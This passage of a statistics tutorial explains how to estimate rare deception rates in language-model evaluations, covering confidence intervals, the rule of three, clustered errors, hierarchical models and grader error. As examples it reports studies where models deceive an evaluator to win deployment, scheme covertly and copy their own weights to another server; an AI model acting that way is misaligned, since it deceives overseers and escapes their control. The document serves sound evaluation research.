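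For deception rates, the more lenient view of Clopper-Pearson seems right. The serious mistake in a safety claim is setting the upper limit too low, and with 3 cases in 100 the Clopper-Pearson and Wilson upper limits are almost the same. Most of the Clopper-Pearson interval's extra width is at the lower end, where it does little harm.

### Simulations with small benchmarks

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

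Textbook intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level at all four benchmark sizes, especially the smallest. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, stayed close to the stated level even on small benchmarks. The textbook intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

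The average shortfall of 2.5 points understates how badly the textbook method does on rare behavior. The simulation averages over all true rates from 0 to 1, and only a small share of those are as low as a typical deception rate. At a true rate of 1%, as calculated above, coverage with 100 rollouts is 63%.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also performed poorly. It draws new samples at random from the study's own labels, with repeats allowed, and measures how much their average varies. If all 100 labels are "honest", every label in each new sample is too, so the interval again has zero width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items and also warns against bootstrap intervals.

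These failures also occur with real data. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Some of the textbook intervals collapsed to a point, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. For a single rate, the researchers recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, both of which take a line or two of code. For 3 cases in 100, the Bayesian interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%.

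Some consider the textbook method good enough for most benchmarks. Miller's approach to error bars is built on the central limit theorem and extends easily to more complicated designs. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works well with thousands of questions. They still favor the alternatives, which do no worse on large benchmarks and much better on small ones, because nobody can say in advance exactly how many questions the theorem needs to work well.

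When deception rates are low, the number of deceptive rollouts is a better guide than the total number of rollouts to whether the choice of interval makes a difference. For 300 deceptive rollouts in 10,000, the Wald interval runs from 2.67% to 3.33% and the Wilson interval from 2.68% to 3.35%, so the choice hardly matters. For 3 in 10,000, the Wald interval starts below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.01% to 0.09%.

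### When no rollout is deceptive

If a model deceives in 0 of 100 rollouts, the best single guess from the data alone is a rate of zero, but the test cannot rule out a low rate. When the true rate is p, the chance that one rollout is honest is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are honest is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would be just unlikely enough to doubt, usually with a probability of 5%:

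(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is known as the rule of three. For 100 rollouts it gives 3%, and the exact solution is 2.95%.

| Rollouts, none deceptive | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Upper limit of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% |
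| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.37% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.003% | 0.0037% |

The last column is higher because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end. Both conventions are common, so two teams that each find no deception in 100 rollouts may report different upper limits, 3.0% and 3.6%.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about a complication rate of zero. They stated the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. In smaller samples the approximation is a little too high, as the first row of the table shows.

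When a test of 100 rollouts finds no deception, the upper bound of about 3% is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well. Lower rates fit better, so the result does not suggest that the true rate is close to 3%. A model that deceives in 1% of rollouts would show no deception in 37% of such tests, and one that deceives in 0.1% would show none in 90% of them. Over a million conversations, the second model would still deceive about 1,000 times.

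A few samples per prompt reveal almost nothing about a model's failure rate on that prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test for harmful answers that used three samples per prompt, in which several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts. Three clean samples are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on that prompt. The samples were drawn at temperature zero, where repeated answers are often nearly identical, so even the 63% limit is too low. The paper concludes that the result reflects an absence of failures in a small number of samples and does not measure reliability under sustained use.

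### When every rollout is deceptive

When the measured deception rate is 100%, the number of honest rollouts is zero. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/n on the honesty rate, and therefore a lower bound of 1 − 3/n on the deception rate.

In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), for example, all four tested models chose deception every time, even when not told to. One model played an AI system that had become misaligned through faulty training, and a second model decided whether to approve it for deployment. The first model could confess or try to deceive the evaluator. It got 15 points if the deception worked and lost 10 if the evaluator rejected it, while a confession earned 5 points or none.

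Pham ran 40 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 20 and 40 with the other models. If a model deceives in all 40 rounds, the 95% lower bound on its deception rate is 92.8%. With 20 out of 20, the bound falls to 86.1%, so the model might still confess about one time in seven. The results are strong evidence that these models nearly always deceive in this game, but they cannot show that a model never confesses. Pham reduced some of the sample sizes after seeing consistently high success rates, and acknowledges that the smaller samples may have missed rare behavior.

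In a second game, a consultant can earn a commission by steering a tourist to the wrong restaurant. Each model played 30, 20 or 15 rounds, depending on the setting. In one 20-round setting with no instruction to scheme, Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 85% of rounds, which gives a Wilson interval from 64% to 95%.

The paper also reports that models succeeded 95% to 100% of the time when they chose to scheme. The sample for that figure includes only the rounds in which they schemed. Llama 3.3 schemed in at most half of the 15 rounds in the low-trust setting, so it made at most seven attempts. Seven successes in seven attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 65%. Arawjo's statistical software, evalstats, does not report any statistics for samples smaller than 15.

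*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how language models intervene to protect people, shows how to present such results. It has 30 rollouts per condition and many counts of 0 or 30, and it gives the Wilson interval for each. The interval is 0% to 11.4% for 0 of 30 and 88.6% to 100% for 30 of 30. The study also warns that these intervals do not extend to other scenarios, because it used only one.

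### How a prior changes a result of zero

When a test has no deceptive rollouts, a Bayesian analysis depends heavily on the prior. A beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* has roughly the same effect as having already seen *a* deceptive rollouts and *b* honest ones. After 100 honest rollouts, the parameters become *a* and *b* + 100, and the posterior mean is *a* / (*a* + *b* + 100). The table shows four priors and what each implies after 0 deceptive rollouts in 100.

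| Prior | Average rate before the test | Average rate after 0 of 100 | 95% upper bound after 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.98% | 2.9% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.27% |

The uniform prior gives nearly the same upper bound as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior lowers the bound by about a third, although statisticians regard both priors as assuming very little. With the prior in the last row, the bound is a tenth of the one the data alone support and the test barely changes the average, so the low bound comes almost entirely from what the researcher believed beforehand.

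Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that researchers should nevertheless use what they already know. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. A prior centered on the old agent's risk lowers the bound to 0.11%. They also point out that the uniform and Jeffreys priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, though nobody believes a rare reaction is that common.

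They add that an upper bound is not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. To work out the chance that she had the disorder, the family needed the test's false-positive rate. The data contained no false positives, but a rate of zero would have made the disorder certain. With the upper bound from the rule of three, the chance was about 2%. With the average of a posterior based on expert advice, it was about 5%. The upper bound therefore made the disorder seem less likely than the evidence suggested. Similarly, if a deception grader has never flagged an honest rollout, a team that uses the upper bound on its false-positive rate can underestimate the chance that a flagged rollout is deceptive.

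The case for informative priors is weaker for deception than for contrast agents. A developer might base a prior on an earlier model in the same family, but a new training method could have changed exactly the behavior being measured, and the developer benefits from a low estimate. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors partly because a more specific choice can be arbitrary and bias the result. In their simulations, a uniform prior made intervals somewhat too wide when true rates clustered around 17%, but the effect shrank quickly with more data. This small loss of precision is worth accepting for a bound that does not depend on the developer's expectations. A team with good prior evidence can also report a second bound based on it.

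### Relative precision

The number of people a model deceives is proportional to its deception rate, so for rare behavior the useful measure of precision is the error relative to the rate. By that measure, 3 cases in 100 gives a very rough estimate, because the upper end of its Wilson interval is about eight times the lower end.

Suppose a team wants the 95% interval to extend no more than 20% of the rate to either side, so that a rate of 1% comes with a range from 0.8% to 1.2%. The textbook formula is accurate enough for planning a sample of this size. Setting 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n] equal to 0.2 × p and solving for n gives

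n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p ≈ 96 × (1 − p) / p

| True deception rate | Rollouts needed | Deceptive rollouts expected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 48 |
| 10% | 864 | 86 |
| 3% | 3,105 | 93 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 95,944 | 96 |

Measuring a rate of 1% therefore takes roughly 10,000 rollouts. For any low rate, the team needs nearly 100 deceptive rollouts, and collecting them takes more rollouts when the behavior is rarer.

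*PresenceBench* (2026) shows how sample size affects the width of an interval. Human raters judged that Claude's replies fell below a minimum safety standard in 3 of 90 cases, or 3.3%, with an exact interval from 0.7% to 9.4%. Across all tested models, the count was 13 of 360, which is almost the same rate (3.6%), but the interval was about half as wide, from 1.9% to 6.1%.

Most deception tests have hundreds of rollouts, so they can show that a rate is below a few percent but cannot measure a rate of 1% with any precision. Sampling alone is impractical for rates far below 1/n, where n is the number of rollouts, so estimating them requires methods that use more than the count of deceptive rollouts.

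## Few scenarios, many rollouts

Scenarios take more work to build than to rerun, so a team may write only ten and run each one 100 times. The resulting 1,000 labels contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones.

Rollouts of one scenario share a prompt, a set of tools and an opportunity to deceive. After seeing 50 of them, a team can roughly predict how the next 50 will turn out, but they don't show how the model would behave in a different scenario.

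### Variance between and within scenarios

The standard errors given earlier for 100 scenarios with repeated rollouts follow from a general formula in Miller, which treats the scenarios as random draws from a wider population. Let n be the number of scenarios and K the number of rollouts of each. Let B be the variance of p(s) between scenarios, and W the average of p(s) × (1 − p(s)), the variance within them. Then

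variance of the measured rate = (B + W / K) / n

A single label from a randomly drawn scenario has variance B + W. Averaging K rollouts of the same scenario divides W by K but does not change B, because all K rollouts have the same elicitation probability. Averaging over n independently drawn scenarios then divides the sum, B + W/K, by n.

A team can compute the standard error without knowing B or W by averaging the labels within each scenario, taking the standard deviation of the n averages and dividing by √n. Miller warns against pooling all n × K labels and applying the ordinary formula, because several answers to one question are not independent.

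### One bad scenario in ten

Suppose a model never deceives in nine of the ten scenarios and deceives in half the rollouts of the tenth. Its overall deception rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

If the claim concerns only these ten scenarios, the uncertainty comes from token sampling alone. The bad scenario's rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. That scenario makes up a tenth of the average, so the overall rate has a standard error of 0.5 points. This is slightly too low, because the formula assumes the nine clean scenarios have a true rate of exactly zero.

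If the ten scenarios represent a wider population, the data are ten scenario averages, nine of them 0 and one 0.5. Their standard deviation is 0.158, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, ten times as large.

| Calculation | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| These ten scenarios only | 0.50 |
| All 1,000 labels treated as independent | 0.69 |
| Ten scenarios drawn from a wider population | 5.0 |

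A team that enters "50 of 1,000" into a calculator gets the middle row, which is wrong for both claims.

To see where the 5 points come from, imagine a population in which the model has a 50% chance of deceiving in one scenario out of ten and never deceives in the rest. The true rate is 5%, but teams that each draw ten scenarios would get quite different results.

| Bad scenarios among the ten | Share of teams | Measured rate, approximately |
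|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 15% or more |

About a third of the teams would see no deception in 1,000 rollouts. If they applied the rule of three to those rollouts, they would report an upper bound of 0.3%, far below the true rate. The same reasoning is valid when applied to the ten scenarios. If none of the ten produces deception, up to 26% of scenarios in the population could still regularly lead to it.

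### Clustered standard errors and the design effect

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which start from the variance for independent labels and add a term for the similarity within clusters. With N labels in total,

clustered variance = independent variance + (1 / N²) × Σ (label − mean) × (other label − mean)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different rollouts from the same scenario. If two rollouts of a scenario tend to fall on the same side of the overall mean, the products of their deviations from it are mostly positive and the variance grows. If the rollouts are unrelated, the products cancel out and the ordinary formula is right. For the ten scenarios, this gives a standard error of 4.7 points. The usual correction for a small number of clusters multiplies the variance by 10/9 here, which raises the standard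 error to 5 points.

The adjustment can be large on real tests. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests with related questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each math problem in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Standard error if independent | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
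| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Survey statisticians summarize the same correction in one number, the design effect. If each scenario has m rollouts and the labels of two rollouts of the same scenario have correlation r, the variance is larger than it would be for independent labels by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

In terms of Miller's formula, r is B / (B + W), the share of total variance that lies between scenarios. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rollouts that would be equally informative. The table shows the effective sample size for ten scenarios with 100 rollouts each.

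| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 503 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in the data, halves the effective sample size. In the example with one bad scenario, r is about 0.5, so the 1,000 rollouts give an effective sample size of about 20. More rollouts of the same scenarios would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by r, which is also about 20 here.

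Treating the result as 1 case in an effective sample of 20 and using the Wilson formula gives a rough interval of about 1% to 24%. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side of 5% gives −5% to 15%, which includes impossible negative rates. Neither interval is precise, because the estimate of r depends on a single scenario.

Clusters can be larger than a scenario. *SWE-DeceptionBench* collected 5,040 responses from seven models, but the 720 prompts behind them all come from 60 base scenarios. Each base scenario has two forms. In the active deception form, the user asks for something impossible and the model may pretend it can be done. In the passive deception form, the user openly asks for help in misleading someone. Each form has a neutral version, one with a promised reward and one with added pressure, all in both Chinese and English, which makes twelve prompts per base scenario.

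The researchers used a source-case bootstrap to check their comparisons of conditions and languages. It resamples whole cases, each with all the responses derived from it. If a case produces unusual responses in every version, those responses are all drawn or left out together, so the interval reflects the number of cases rather than the number of responses.

The benchmark's results for individual stages of software development have the same problem. The active deception rate was 64.8% in system design and 43.1% in development. Each rate comes from 420 responses, which would give a standard error of about 2.4 points if the responses were independent. But each stage has only ten base scenarios. If responses to the same base scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 13.3 and the standard error nearly 9 points, which would make the gap between the two stages much less convincing.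 The paper treats the differences between stages as descriptive only.

### What hand-built scenarios can represent

The 5-point standard error assumes that the ten scenarios are a random sample from a population, which is almost never true of deception tests. Researchers think of situations in which a model might deceive, write them up and discard the ones that do not work. They disagree about whether such scenarios represent any wider population, and published studies treat the question differently.

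One analysis in Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) fits the narrow reading. Scheming here means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developer or user wants. To compare an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with the released one, Apollo added up the scheming and non-scheming rollouts from seven tasks and computed one interval for each version. These intervals reflect chance variation in the rollouts, but they would not widen if the rates differed greatly between tasks.

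There is a reasonable case for this approach. If the scenarios weren't drawn at random, a standard error for "the population" assumes a random draw that never took place, and nobody can say which situations the population contains. Some claims also don't require a population. Apollo originally regarded its tasks as an existence proof, in which any rate above zero shows that a model is capable of basic scheming, and one scenario is enough to show that. A developer who runs the same ten scenarios on every new version to catch regressions can also use the smaller standard error.

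People usually go beyond the narrow claim. Apollo had advised Anthropic not to deploy the early version of Opus 4. It later suggested a more accurate wording, which said that the model deceived at such high rates in the tests that "everyday users are likely to experience forms of deception". This is a prediction about situations outside the seven tasks, and Apollo acknowledged that it is hard to extrapolate from these tests to real deployment.

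For a prediction like this one, the larger standard error is the better guide, even though the population is partly imaginary. It indicates roughly how much the rate could change if the same people wrote another ten scenarios in the same way. It may be too large if the writers deliberately made the scenarios as different as possible, or too small if they mostly reused one idea. But the differences between the existing scenarios are the only evidence in the data about how a new one might turn out.

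A standard error doesn't account for how researchers selected their scenarios. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios written by three language models. The researchers first ran each candidate scenario on four models, giving each model a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it, and kept the scenario only if at least one of them schemed. Scheming rates on the 400 will therefore tend to be higher than rates on all the candidates. Three of the five models in the final test had also been used in the selection. Another 4,000 scenarios chosen in the same way would shrink the standard error but not remove this bias.

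*SWE-DeceptionBench* also used a language model to write its scenarios. The model generated 20 candidates for each of six stages of software development, and the researchers kept the ten they judged most realistic and suitable. They list selection bias among the threats to their results.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* is at the other extreme, with questions generated by a program. The program pairs common first and last names at random, arranges the people in a chain of contacts and shuffles the list of facts. This produces a random sample of 1,000 questions for each type and length, so a standard error for the population is appropriate. But that population consists only of puzzles about who can contact whom, so for a claim about deception in general, the 1,000 questions are closer to one scenario than to 1,000.

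### How much rates vary with the scenario and its wording

The available results suggest that B is often large. If deception rates were similar across scenarios, B would be small and the dispute would hardly matter.

Apollo Research found that newer and more capable models schemed more on average, but with large differences between tasks. In several cases, a newer model schemed significantly less than its predecessor on some tasks and significantly more on others. A team that had built only one of these tasks could have concluded that the newer model schemes more or that it schemes less, depending on the task.

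Comparing the early and released versions of Opus 4 shows the same pattern. In one setting, Apollo told the model to achieve its goal and said that nothing else mattered. The released version did better than the early one on four tasks and worse on three. In the other setting, the model received a goal without this pressure or, in one task, no goal at all. The released version did better on five tasks and worse on one, and the pooled scheming rate roughly halved. The drop is clear for these seven tasks but is weaker evidence about other tasks, because if improvements and regressions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time.

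Small details within a scenario can matter too. In one of Apollo's tasks, a model can copy its own weights to another server. The files were originally far too small to contain a model, and newer models noticed and concluded that the situation was implausible. Others checked the date and found it wrong. Apollo had to change the file sizes and generate believable dates, so the task measured something different after the repair.

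Ruan and colleagues varied such features by switching parts of the instructions on and off in the same 400 situations. With no long-term goal, pressure or hint, scheming rates ranged from 22% to 32% across models. Pressure alone, such as a threat to replace the model, added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A stated long-term goal raised the rate to 74–81%. With 400 independent scenarios, the standard error of a 25% rate is about 2.2 points, so one sentence about a goal changed the result by more than 20 standard errors.

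Models also responded differently to the same change. Replacing a light hint about how to pursue the goal with a detailed one raised o1's rate from 71% to 98%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 63% to 69%. The absolute rates deserve some caution because the grader appears to have over-flagged. In a check against human labels, it caught every case of scheming, but its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%. With no missed cases, the two can be equal at that level only if the grader also flagged every honest rollout in the sample.

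Rewording a question can change the rate even when the logic stays the same. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* asks models either whether one person can contact another or whether the person *cannot*. Its behavior score is the share of cases in which a model answers the full question wrongly but an easier follow-up correctly. The table shows the scores for questions with ten people.

| Model | Direct question | Reversed question | Combined score |
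|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.5% | 17.4% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44.9% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.9% | 58.4% | 47.0% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o mini would rank as more honest than GPT-4o on a test with only direct questions, but far less honest on one with only reversed questions. The combined score is a geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two rates. The researchers chose it to cancel out a model's general preference for "yes" or "no". But it also gives o3-mini a score of zero, despite a rate of 10.4% on reversed questions, because its rate on direct questions is zero.

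Milder rewording had less effect on strong models. A language model rephrased each of the 1,000 questions without changing the facts. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave the same yes or no answer to nearly all versions of a question, while the answers of weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B were closer to an even split. When a model answers every variant the same way, more variants add little, just like more rollouts of one scenario.

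*SWE-DeceptionBench* shows how an average can hide such variation. Active deception rates were 57.1% in Chinese and 58.8% in English, and passive deception rates were 64.3% and 63.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the source-case bootstrap intervals included zero. Individual models had wider gaps, in both directions. Qwen3.7-Max's active rate was 12.8 points higher in English, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's passive rate was 13.3 points higher in Chinese. Pressure had a much larger effect on GPT-5.5, raising its active rate from 2.5% to 55.0%.

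### Hierarchical models

A team with a few rollouts of each scenario can estimate each scenario's rate separately, which gives very noisy figures, or assume that all scenarios have the same rate, which is usually false. A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two. It allows the rates to differ but assumes they come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution and the individual rates together.

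Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a set of such models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In a simple version for deception, scenario j has elicitation probability pⱼ and yields yⱼ deceptive rollouts out of K:

yⱼ ~ Binomial(K, pⱼ)

logit(pⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. It can take any value, so a normal distribution suits it. The parameter μ describes a typical scenario, and σ describes the spread between scenarios. The method is Bayesian, so the researcher also chooses priors for μ and σ. A computer then draws thousands of samples from the posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of the samples for any quantity is its 95% interval.

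The model pulls each scenario's estimate toward the overall average, an effect known as shrinkage. The fewer rollouts a scenario has, the stronger the pull. A variant, the beta-binomial model, makes this easy to calculate. It draws each pⱼ from a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration φ. The concentration has the same effect as adding φ earlier rollouts at the average rate, so the estimate for a scenario is (μφ + yⱼ) / (φ + K). The table uses μ = 5% and φ = 10.

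| Result in one scenario | Raw rate | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 16.7% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 36.8% |

An ordinary scenario could easily produce two deceptive rollouts in five by chance, so the estimate falls by more than half. With forty in a hundred, the estimate barely changes, because an ordinary scenario could not easily produce that many by chance.

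The beta-binomial model suits data in which an AI model nearly always or nearly never does something in a given scenario, as in the example with nine clean scenarios and one bad one. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on GAIA, a test of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models passed every attempt or failed every attempt. The beta-binomial model did better than an otherwise similar binomial one on a criterion that estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data.

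Hierarchical models also help when scenarios have unequal numbers of rollouts. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate falls midway between the two domains' accuracies. Without such a model, a deception scenario run far more often than the others would dominate the overall rate.

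The approach also has support outside the institute. Arawjo built the evalstats software on conventional methods but agrees that Bayesian methods are more principled for small studies. Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for tests with fewer than 20 observations each, partly because running a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

But these models are weakest when there are few scenarios, even if there are many observations. To predict anything about a new scenario, the model needs σ, the spread between scenarios, and each scenario provides only one piece of evidence about it. The next table shows how well different numbers of scenarios determine the spread, assuming a normal distribution and enough rollouts to know each scenario's rate exactly.

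| Scenarios | 95% confidence interval for the spread, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 |

With ten scenarios, the true spread could be almost twice the estimate. With two, the data barely constrain the spread, so the estimate depends largely on the prior. The coding and reasoning example has this problem. Its prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of the probability below 0.2 on the logit scale, yet each of the two measured scores lies about 0.9 from their midpoint. With thousands of answers per domain, this prior hardly affects the two scores, but it would make a prediction for a third domain look much more certain than it is.

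Clustered standard errors have the same problem of too little information, though it is less visible. A team that missed the bad scenario would compute a clustered standard error of zero, whereas a hierarchical model would at least return an interval with some width. With few scenarios, a team should refit the model with a wider prior on σ and report how much the interval changes. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software likewise recommends using it only after exploring the data and understanding the candidate models.

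Luettgau and colleagues also suggest that hierarchical estimates let researchers generalize more confidently to new settings, including real deployment. That holds only if the new settings resemble draws from the same distribution as the tested ones, an assumption that fitting the statistical model does not test.

### Splitting a budget between scenarios and rollouts

With an unlimited supply of scenarios, the best design would be to run each one once. The next table applies Miller's formula to the population in which one scenario in ten leads to deception half the time, so B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. Every row uses 1,000 rollouts.

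| Scenarios | Rollouts of each | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 |

Scenarios do cost something, so a team has to weigh the price of a new one against the price of more rollouts. Suppose a scenario costs c to write and check, and a rollout costs d to run and grade. With n scenarios and K rollouts of each, the total cost is n × (c + K × d). Minimizing the variance for a fixed total gives

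best K = √[(c / d) × (W / B)]

The best number of rollouts per scenario, K, is higher when scenarios are expensive and when most of the variation lies within them. It grows only with the square root of a scenario's cost, so a scenario that costs 100 times as much justifies ten times as many rollouts. If a scenario costs $100 and a rollout costs $1, the best K for this population is about 10.5. The table shows what a budget of $11,000 would buy.

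| Rollouts of each scenario | Scenarios affordable | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 104 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 91 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 55 | 2.0 |

Anything from 5 to 20 rollouts per scenario works about equally well, so a rough guess at the costs is enough to choose a number. At the same prices, ten scenarios with 100 rollouts each cost $2,000 and give a standard error of 4.8 points. For slightly less money, a team could run 18 scenarios ten times each and reduce the standard error to 3.7 points.

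A pilot study needs at least two rollouts per scenario to estimate B and W. The variance of the scenario averages overstates B by W / K, which comes from token sampling, so the team subtracts W / K. Miller advises drawing whole clusters for the pilot, which for *SWE-DeceptionBench* would mean all the versions of each chosen base scenario. A pilot of five or ten scenarios gives only a rough estimate of B, and one that finds no deception gives no useful estimate. In that case it is safer to assume that r is large and spend more on scenarios.

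Rewording a scenario takes little extra work and no extra rollouts. A team can write ten versions of the same situation, with different names, details and phrasing, and run each once instead of running one prompt ten times. The average then no longer depends on one choice of words. The ten versions still count as one cluster when the team calculates the standard error.

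## Errors by the graders that label deception

The intervals calculated so far assume that every label is correct, but graders make mistakes. When deception is rare, the honest rollouts that graders mislabel as deceptive can outnumber the real cases, even if graders mislabel only a small share of the honest rollouts.

### False flags at a low base rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of deceptive rollouts it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest rollouts it leaves unflagged. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and a model deceives in 100 of 10,000 rollouts.

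| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The measured deception rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%, and only 31% of the flags are right. The grader errs less often on honest rollouts than on deceptive ones, but there are 99 times as many honest ones, so they produce most of the flags. The large sample does not correct this error. The textbook confidence interval for 288 flags in 10,000 rollouts is 2.6% to 3.2%, which excludes the true rate.

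The same grader works much better when deception is common.

| True deception rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 98% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

If a new training method cut a model's deception rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.1%.

Overall accuracy can be high despite this problem. This grader labels 97.9% of the 10,000 rollouts correctly, but a grader that called every rollout honest would get 99% right. Many studies instead report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers often call values above 0.8 "almost perfect". Measured against the correct labels, this grader has a kappa of 0.88 if half the rollouts are deceptive, but only 0.46 if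 1% are. A high kappa on a balanced validation set therefore does not guarantee a high kappa on a test in which deception is rare.

Asad and colleagues checked their grader against human labels and report an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive responses. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of deceptive responses that the grader flags, so the grader's specificity cannot be calculated from it alone. Specificity matters for their lowest rates, such as GLM-4.7-Flash's 1% on ThoughtCrime. That is about one flag in 100 rollouts, and a grader with 99% specificity would produce one on average even if the model never deceived.

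The same arithmetic applies to websites that estimate how many of their posts break the rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flags are wrong. They therefore tune their grader's instructions mainly to avoid false flags. As a rule of thumb, they correct the measured rate when the false positive rate (1 minus the specificity) is at least a tenth of it. In the earlier example, the false positive rate is more than two-thirds of the measured rate.

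### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A team that knows its grader's error rates can work backward from the flagged share to the true rate. Let F be the share of rollouts that the grader flags, R the true deception rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags consist of correct flags on deceptive rollouts and false flags on honest ones:

F = R × Se + (1 − R) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain R gives

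F = R × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and solving for R gives

R = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

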